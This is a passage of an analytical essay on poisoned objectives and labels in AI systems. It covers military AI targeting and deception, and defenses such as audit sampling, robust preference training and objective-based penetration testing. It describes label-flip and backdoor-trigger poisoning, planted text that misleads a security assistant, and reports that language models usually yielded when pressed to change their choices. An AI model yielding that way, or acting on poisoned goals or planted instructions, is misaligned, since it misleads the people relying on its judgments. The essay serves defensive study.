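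This fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's expectation that AI could make wars longer and less decisive, but it is weak evidence that AI was the reason. Threatening the strait is an obvious choice for Iran against any stronger enemy, with or without AI. According to Brenner, Trump was certain that the Iranian government would collapse before it could close the strait. Better targeting software wouldn't have corrected that failure of human judgment.

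The number of targets hit may also have become a misleading measure of success, like the body count in Vietnam. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory." If they did, the campaign lost objective coherence without Iran having to tamper with Maven or its data.

Moral controversy can also arise without an opponent planning it. On the war's first day, a strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly students. Klare cites a *New York Times* report that an investigation had found the United States responsible. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes the questions the strike raised about AI targeting, but US responsibility for the strike doesn't establish that AI caused the error.

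### Attacking the whole system

Chinese military writers have long treated an enemy force as a system to disable, rather than as units to destroy one by one. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, Jeffrey Engstrom's 2018 study for the research organization RAND, describes this doctrine, in which modern war is a contest between "operational systems," each made up of command, reconnaissance, firepower, information warfare and support. An army can win by paralyzing the other side's system even if many of its ships, aircraft and soldiers survive.

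Engstrom identifies four kinds of attack in these writings. The first disrupts the flow of information, for example by jamming data links. The second damages essential functions, such as command or reconnaissance. The third hits the physical nodes that connect the system, and the fourth disrupts its timing, so that its parts stop working together. For an army that relies on a system like Maven, these attacks could mean blocking sensor data, disabling the analysis software, bombing data centers or delaying updates until they are useless.

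Most of these attacks would cut an army's command system, as in Iraq in 1991, and the victim would soon notice. False information could do subtler damage by misdirecting the system while leaving it running. Doctrine is also only evidence of what officers plan to do. Goldfarb and Lindsay ask whether China's own army has the technical skill, flexibility and operational experience to make AI work in wartime, and attacking someone else's system would require many of the same strengths.

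American writers now recommend something similar. Goldman, a strategist at the National Security Agency, and Grossman, a data scientist, argue that armies should compete for "analytic superiority," which means using data and models better than the enemy while preventing the enemy from doing the same. They divide the work into strategy, computing infrastructure, models and operations, and point out that an adversary can attack every step. In one of their examples, each side uses AI to write intelligence assessments. One side adds a new type of data and works faster, while the other poisons that data and hides malicious software in the computers for use in a war.

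The example shows why combining attacks could be effective. An army that finds poisoned data can switch to an older source, unless the opponent has also disabled the computers that hold it. But disabling the computers reveals the break-in to the victim, who may then check the data too, so an attacker who wants a false belief to last has a reason not to attack anything else.

### Whether AI helps the deceiver or the deceived

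The argument that AI favors the defender rests on how much information AI can compare. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US forces in the Middle East fed Maven from 179 data sources in 2024, and more since then. Users share one live picture and can check the labels that AI gives to objects. A dummy tank may look right in a photograph but have no engine heat, radio traffic or fuel deliveries. Software can look for all of these signs, which a human analyst might not have time to do.

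AI may also prompt staff to consider deception. Pfaff gives an example in which software detects that armored vehicles are spread too widely for defense and too irregularly for attack. Staff wonder whether the formation is a feint or protecting something valuable nearby, and they search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either explanation. Without AI, they might have dismissed the odd spacing as noise.

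Linking the data can also make tampering harder. Pfaff notes that computer scientists first developed "entanglement," which ties pieces of data together, partly to protect the data. Someone who alters one record then has to alter the related records too, or the change is easier to detect.

The opposite case is that AI finds things well but is easy to fool. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, an Australian defense paper, argues that AI is better and faster than people at finding objects in a cluttered scene, but that this ability "lacks robustness." It therefore expects armies to use AI for both detection and deception. A 2019 War on the Rocks article went further and suggested that deception could be AI's "killer app," because technologies of misdirection seemed to have the advantage. The article predates Maven's current form, so it is poor evidence about whether deception has the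 advantage now.

The number of sources also overstates the protection they provide, because many may share a weakness, like the three sensors that all looked for the same heat signature. If n sources have errors with the same average correlation ρ (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), their average is only as precise as that of this many independent sources:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 179 sources, the result is about 64 at a correlation of 0.01, between nine and ten at 0.1, and about three at 0.3. Adding more sources of the same kind hardly helps, so a deceiver who knows what the sources have in common may have far less to fake than if all 179 were independent.

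A shared picture also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose five headquarters assess the enemy separately, and a deception has a 20% chance of fooling each one. If they instead pool their data and use one model, the chance of fooling it might be only 5%, but when it is fooled, all five headquarters accept the wrong answer.

| | Separate assessments | One shared assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of headquarters fooled | 1 | 0.25 |
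| Chance of fooling at least one | 67% | 5% |
| Chance of fooling all five | 0.03% | 5% |

The shared system is much better against an opponent who needs to fool only one headquarters, for instance to slip a convoy past it, but about 150 times worse against one who needs to fool all five, as a large surprise attack might require. Real headquarters often read the same intelligence, so their assessments wouldn't be fully independent and the 150-fold difference would be smaller. Brenner makes a related argument that surprise would become more likely if governments' competing AI systems did reach a consensus.

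In *Age of Deception*, Lindsay (2025) accepts part of both cases. Complex digital systems give deceivers more opportunities, but they also make it easier for deceivers to fool themselves and for targets to deceive them. An opponent who plants false data has to judge whether the target believed it, and may do so using AI that the target is also trying to deceive.

The evidence doesn't settle the matter, because there are few public results from trials in which one side uses decoys and false data against a system that combines many sources. The US Army's Ivy Sting exercises, which Pfaff describes, expanded from one networked firing system and one command node to three systems and six nodes. Those numbers measure how much the Army can connect, but not how well the network resists deception. Until there are better measurements, it is most reasonable to expect that AI will make simple, local tricks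 harder and make a deception that distorts the shared picture more valuable.

Speed makes such a deception more harmful. Pfaff warns that weak assumptions can spread quickly through a badly designed system. Suppose an army takes six hours to discover a false belief, and 2% of its strikes depend on that belief. At 50 strikes a day, it will probably make none of those strikes in that time. At 1,000 a day, it will make about five. AI could also help the army discover its mistakes sooner, but it would have to discover them 20 times faster to avoid extra wrongful strikes.

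## Detecting and resisting a change of objective

An organization can limit the damage from a corrupted objective by finding it early, but ordinary security monitoring does little to help. Security teams watch for stolen passwords, malicious software and unusual network traffic. An insider who rewrites a labeling guideline logs in with their own password and has permission to edit the document. The hospital's servers and models keep working, and no alarm goes off.

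Performance figures can be just as reassuring. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on preference data after randomly swapping some of the labels. Swapping 10% lowered the models' accuracy at picking the preferred answer by only 0.9 percentage points, too little to prompt most reviews. The models then chose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Even a model trained with half of its labels swapped scored its choices higher when it had more answers to choose from, but a reward model trained on the original labels rated those choices no better than random ones. A dashboard that tracked only the corrupted model's scores would have shown steady improvement.

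Wu could detect even the 10% swap with statistical tests, but the tests required either training several models or having a reference known to be clean, and an organization under attack often has neither option.

### Measuring outcomes independently

An organization can get a clean reference by having outsiders measure the goal itself. For example, the hospital could ask doctors from another hospital to follow up a sample of patients and decide who had needed urgent care. These doctors would not see the triage labels or the ranking.

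In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) measured how much this kind of independence matters when an auditor is looking for false labels. They studied an attack that flips 3% of the labels in a set of 50,000 small images and leaves the images unchanged. A model trained on those labels loses only about three points of accuracy on ordinary images, but when images of one kind contain the attacker's trigger, it misclassifies 99.7% of them.

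The auditor's check uses a model to find the images most similar to each image, and flags the image if most of them have a different label. When Dey and Islam used the model trained on the corrupted labels, the check scored 0.546 in one test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same check on the same labels scored 0.967 with a public image model that had never seen those labels. The corrupted model did badly because it had learned to group the mislabeled images with their false labels.

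Independent measurement costs money, and the true outcome may become known too late to prevent harm. An opponent can also corrupt the independent source or get the organization to ignore it, as when the Germans trusted Britain's double agents over their own radio tracking.

### How many decisions to audit

Checking every outcome is usually too expensive, but a random sample can reveal a lot. If an attacker has corrupted a share p of all decisions, the chance that n random checks will include at least one of them is:

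1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one case. At ten minutes each, they take about 50 hours. The number of checks needed is nearly the same whether the hospital makes 10,000 decisions a year or a million.

The calculation assumes that auditors recognize every corrupted decision they review, and that the attacker needs to corrupt at least 1% of decisions. The table shows how the result changes when those assumptions are false.

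| Situation | Chance that 300 checks find a corrupted decision | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of all decisions corrupted | 95% | 299 |
| The same, but auditors recognize only half of the corrupted decisions | 78% | 598 |
| One in five decisions corrupted, but only for a group that makes up 0.5% of visits | 26% | 2,995 |
| The same, with all the checks on that group | Almost 100% | 14 |
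| Auditors use the corrupted standard | 0% | No number is enough |

An attacker who targets only one kind of patient can seriously harm that group while corrupting just 0.1% of all decisions. The hospital can respond by checking a separate sample of decisions for each group. With 50 groups and 14 checks in each, that makes 700 checks, which is still manageable. But the hospital has to define the right groups. If it divides patients by age and symptoms, it may miss an attack on everyone referred by a particular clinic.

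More checks don't help if the auditors use the same corrupted standard. If the hospital's guideline lists chest pain in patients under 40 as not urgent, auditors who apply the guideline will approve every decision that follows it. They need to judge cases by what happened to the patient, or by an older version of the guideline that the attacker could not have changed.

Finding a wrong decision also doesn't reveal an attack. In the earlier example with three honest annotators, the majority was wrong on 2.8% of visits. A sample of 300 would contain about eight of those mistakes and three corrupted decisions. Eleven errors instead of eight would not stand out, so auditors have to look for what the errors have in common. They should also choose the sample after the decisions are final, because an attacker who knows which cases they will check can avoid corrupting those cases.

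### Several metrics, some of them secret

Watching several metrics makes gaming harder, but an attacker who knows all of them can plan for them, as Raff and colleagues showed in accounting simulations.

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) discusses several ways to keep people from planning around a metric, including keeping it secret, setting part of it after the work is done, and leaving part of it to chance. Suppose a clinic gains 2.5 units if it successfully games the hospital's measure, and spends 1 unit on each measure it games. With a single known measure, the clinic comes out 1.5 units ahead. If the hospital instead draws one of three measures at random at the end of the year, the clinic loses on average whether it games one measure (gaining 0.83 and spending 1) or all three (gaining 2.5 and spending 3).

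These methods also affect honest people, who may lose motivation if they can't tell what the hospital will reward. As Manheim points out, people gradually work out a secret metric by seeing who gets rewarded, and managers whose own results depend on it may leak it. Schools write new test questions each year for this reason, but pupils who know the usual types of question still have an unfair advantage.

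Secrecy also conflicts with accountability. Patients and staff can't object to a measure they can't see, and a secret metric gives no protection against the person who chooses it. It may even help that person, because fewer people could notice a hostile change. Manheim suggests a compromise, which is to commit in advance to a random procedure and carry it out at the end. The hospital could publish all of its possible measures and have an outside body draw the weights at random. Clinics couldn't plan for the result, but anyone could check it afterward. Manheim's comparison of these methods is based on reasoning, without experiments.

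### Label records and training that tolerates bad labels

A labeling company can record who produced each label, when, and under which version of the guidelines. These records make corrupted labels much easier to repair, though they don't prevent corruption. If the faulty chest pain guideline was in use for 12 weeks, at 10,000 visits a week, the supplier could use the records to find those 120,000 visits and recheck the roughly 6,000 that the new line affected. Without records, it might have to recheck five years of labels. Different people should control the records and the labels, because someone who can edit both can defeat this safeguard.

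Suppliers can also look for hostile annotators. *Minority Reports* (2025) describes a method by Jagabathula and colleagues that tracks repeated disagreements and filters out the workers responsible. The method works against a lone attacker but can backfire if most of the annotators are wrong. In the earlier example, the two annotators who secretly copied from the same chatbot would always agree with each other but would agree with the honest third only 82% of the time, so the honest annotator would look like the one to filter out.

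Another approach is to combine ratings in a way that limits each person's influence. Suppose five raters want to give a summary 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 out of 10. If the last rater exaggerates and gives it 10, the average rises from 5.8 to 6.4, but the median stays at 6. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing training methods lack this protection, and that one strategic rater can be enough to substantially misalign a model. It also proves that with k raters, any method that gives nobody a reason to misreport must perform k times worse than the best possible policy. The paper proposes a method based on the median that gives only approximate protection but, under certain assumptions about the data, approaches the best policy as the numbers of raters and samples grow.

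Developers can also remove the comparisons whose labels would do the most damage if flipped. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* does this with a method called Trim-K, which drops the K comparisons where a flip could have the largest effect, without trying to identify the corrupt ones. In log-linear models, developers can calculate these effects before training, just as attackers can.

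In one test, the attacker flipped the 48,000 most influential of 160,000 comparisons. Trim-K reduced the gap between the resulting model and one trained on clean data from 0.155 to 0.018, where 0 means no difference. It did less well against an attacker aiming for a particular target model, where the gap was only 9.3% smaller with a version of Trim-K than with a simpler defense that just kept the model close to its starting point.

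Trim-K also discards honest comparisons, and if the attack is small, losing them can do more harm than the flipped labels would have. The developer has to guess K, and the guarantee fails if the attacker flips more than K labels. The proof covers only log-linear models, though the paper includes preliminary tests on small models of other kinds.

Dey and Islam report similar drawbacks for images. SPECTRE, a published defense, stopped the attack in one test by deleting 20% of the images in every class. A check based on the public image model deleted only 6%, and the retrained model was more accurate and harder to attack. But in three harder tests, that check left about a quarter of the attack in place. An attacker who knew how the defenses worked could also get past the type of check that otherwise performed best.

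Dey and Islam also warn against choosing a defense by how well it detects false labels. In two of their four tests, a rival method detected false labels better than theirs but left the attack more than twice as successful. They recommend retraining the model on the remaining data and measuring how well the attack still works.

### Separating duties and logging changes

None of these methods will catch a harmful guideline that every annotator follows correctly, and automatic checks can help enforce it. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber in which a language model splits written labeling instructions into simple rules and checks annotators' work against them. Annotators accepted and fixed 82% of the errors it flagged. If someone had corrupted the instructions, the same system would have pushed annotators toward applying the corrupted rule more consistently.

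An organization therefore needs to protect the text itself. It can require one person to propose a change to a guideline, system prompt or reward rule and a different person to approve it, and record both versions in a log that neither can edit. It can also test the change's effect before approval. For example, the hospital's supplier could have its annotators relabel 500 past visits under the proposed wording. Ordinary mistakes would change about 27 labels even if the wording stayed the same. Adding the line about chest pain would raise the total to about 49, and roughly half of the changed labels would belong to younger patients with chest pain.

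The evidence for separating duties comes mostly from failures. xAI had a review process in 2025, but reviewers missed one unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, and someone bypassed them to make another. A rule that people can skip is much weaker than software that blocks any change a second person hasn't approved. An insider may respond by splitting a harmful change into many small edits, each too minor to worry a reviewer. The organization can counter this by comparing the current guideline with last year's version as well as last week's. Separation helps least against the most influential insider, an executive who supervises both the author and the approver.

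### Staff who can challenge a target

Nurses who see that a hospital's sickest patients are waiting too long may notice a bad objective before any auditor does. This helps the hospital only if the nurses can challenge the objective and someone has to answer them. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about its sycophantic model, but the company released it anyway.

Asking people to confirm a decision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant praised the accuracy of an answer that wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

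AI reviewers have a different weakness. Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models, all now outdated. Nine almost always noticed when someone calmly attributed the wrong choice to them. But when someone pressed the models to change a choice they had made, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. An insider might get past an AI reviewer by insisting.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that human confirmation is a stronger control when reviewers have independent evidence, can see where information came from, understand how uncertain it is, and have the time and authority to disagree. They have not tested this, but it fits Wu's results, since the participants could no longer see both answers.

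Staff can also challenge a metric before anyone uses it. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming," in which staff imagine how people could exploit a proposed metric and then change it to prevent that. This takes little more than a meeting. But a saboteur can raise endless objections, as the *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* advised, so the organization needs a deadline for deciding each challenge.

### Why limiting optimization doesn't stop an exploiter

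In the paper that introduced goal poisoning, Manheim writes that limiting how hard a system optimizes a metric can prevent accidental over-optimization but is not an effective defense against an opponent who exploits the system. A system limited in this way can accept any option that is good enough, or choose at random among the best tenth instead of always taking the top one.

In the earlier decoy example, a victim that always chose the highest-scoring option picked one of the ten decoys about 67% of the time. Choosing at random from the top tenth reduces that to about 12%, but if the opponent responds by adding 100 decoys instead of ten, the rate rises to about 63%.

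Limiting optimization works well against a flaw that stays the same, but an opponent can adapt to the limit. The victim therefore also has to make decoys harder to use, for example by charging suppliers a deposit or investigating options whose scores are unreliable.

### Testing whether an adversary can defeat an objective

Organizations can look for such weaknesses by attacking their own systems. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose an objective-based penetration test with six steps, shown here for the security assistant described earlier.

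| Step | What the testers do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Define the operational objective | Nobody downgrades or closes a serious incident without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation |
| 2 | Map the AI behavior that affects it | Summaries, severity ratings, ticket updates and recommendations to escalate |
| 3 | List what an adversary could influence | Web pages, file names, email headers and ticket comments that the assistant reads |
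| 4 | Decide in advance what counts as failure | The assistant rates a serious alert too low, leaves out key evidence or recommends closing the case |
| 5 | Run the scenarios | Process a known serious alert without planted text, then repeat with planted text |
| 6 | Report the evidence | The adversary's abilities, the number of trials, the success rate, the harm and possible fixes |

Deciding in advance what counts as failure keeps testers from treating every odd answer as a successful attack. If the assistant repeats a planted sentence in its summary but still escalates the alert, Allahbakhsh and colleagues would call the assistant susceptible, not penetrated. They also have separate categories for attacks that work only under certain settings and for mistakes that no adversary caused.

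The number of trials matters because the assistant may respond differently each time. If an attack fails in all 20 trials, it could still work up to 14% of the time (at 95% confidence). Testers need 59 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from an attack that works one time in 20.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues report no trial of the workflow on a real system, so nobody knows whether it finds more problems than existing tests do. The workflow also depends on a correct objective. If an insider has already changed the definition of a serious incident, the assistant can pass every test while ignoring the incidents that matter. The run without planted text would not reveal this, because it uses the same definition. Testers could avoid this by asking analysts from another organization to define the failures, but that adds time and cost.

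### What current security guidance covers

Published guidance covers corrupted labels better than corrupted goals. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a standard reference that catalogs attacks on machine learning. It was written for NIST, the US government's standards institute, which says it covers poisoning, evasion, privacy attacks and misuse, and discusses the limits of some existing defenses. Label flipping is a form of poisoning, so it falls within the catalog's scope.

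NIST is also adapting its general security controls to AI through what it calls overlays, which it says will address components such as training and test data, model weights and configuration settings. Labels are part of the training data, and a system prompt or reward rule would probably count as a configuration setting. In January, NIST (2026) released an outline for predictive AI as a discussion draft. The project has since changed its name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems.

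MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a catalog of techniques that attackers use against AI. MITRE (2026) reports that it has begun to develop playbooks for imitating such attacks, starting with prompt injection against organizations' chatbots. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes lists of common risks for machine learning and language models, which include prompt injection and giving AI agents too much authority.

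Allahbakhsh and colleagues reviewed all three organizations' guidance and concluded that none of it fully specifies when changing an AI system's behavior counts as a successful attack on the system's purpose. They credit NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with considering an organization's wider context, but it isn't a method for testing against adversaries. The review supports their own proposal, so they had a reason to emphasize the gap.

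*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) has a similar bias. It rates existing guidance on seven dimensions and gives Cisco's own framework full marks on every one. None of the seven covers whether a metric or labeling rule still reflects the organization's goals. The framework does list "goal hijacking" among 19 aims an attacker might have, but its example is direct prompt injection, which redirects a system while it is running. An organization could therefore follow this guidance carefully without making anyone responsible for checking who changed the definition of "urgent."

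### Speed and trust

Every additional check takes time. If the security assistant proposes 300 downgrades a day and analysts spend five minutes confirming each one, they need 25 hours of work a day. At 30 seconds each, they need two and a half hours, but they will probably read little beyond the assistant's own summary, which an attacker would have manipulated. Manheim expects constant pressure to put performance ahead of safety and thinks safe systems are unlikely to be as fast as unsafe ones.

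An organization can save time by reserving the slowest checks for decisions that are important or hard to reverse. For example, it can scrutinize every change to a guideline, since such changes are far rarer than new labels. An attacker may then concentrate on small decisions, so the organization still needs to audit some of those at random.

Too much suspicion also does damage. Suppose 1% of proposed guideline changes are hostile, and reviewers catch 90% of those but wrongly suspect 5% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 changes, they will suspect nine hostile ones and about 50 honest ones, so about 85% of the changes they suspect will be honest. Staff who expect to be accused will stop proposing corrections, and existing errors in the hospital's guidelines will remain. The CIA's hunt for a Soviet master plot had a similar effect.

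The hospital can repair the harm without first settling who is guilty. If relabeling past visits shows that a new line would send younger patients with chest pain to the back of the queue, the hospital can reject the line whether its author was careless or hostile. It can save investigations for repeated changes that benefit the same person or clinic.
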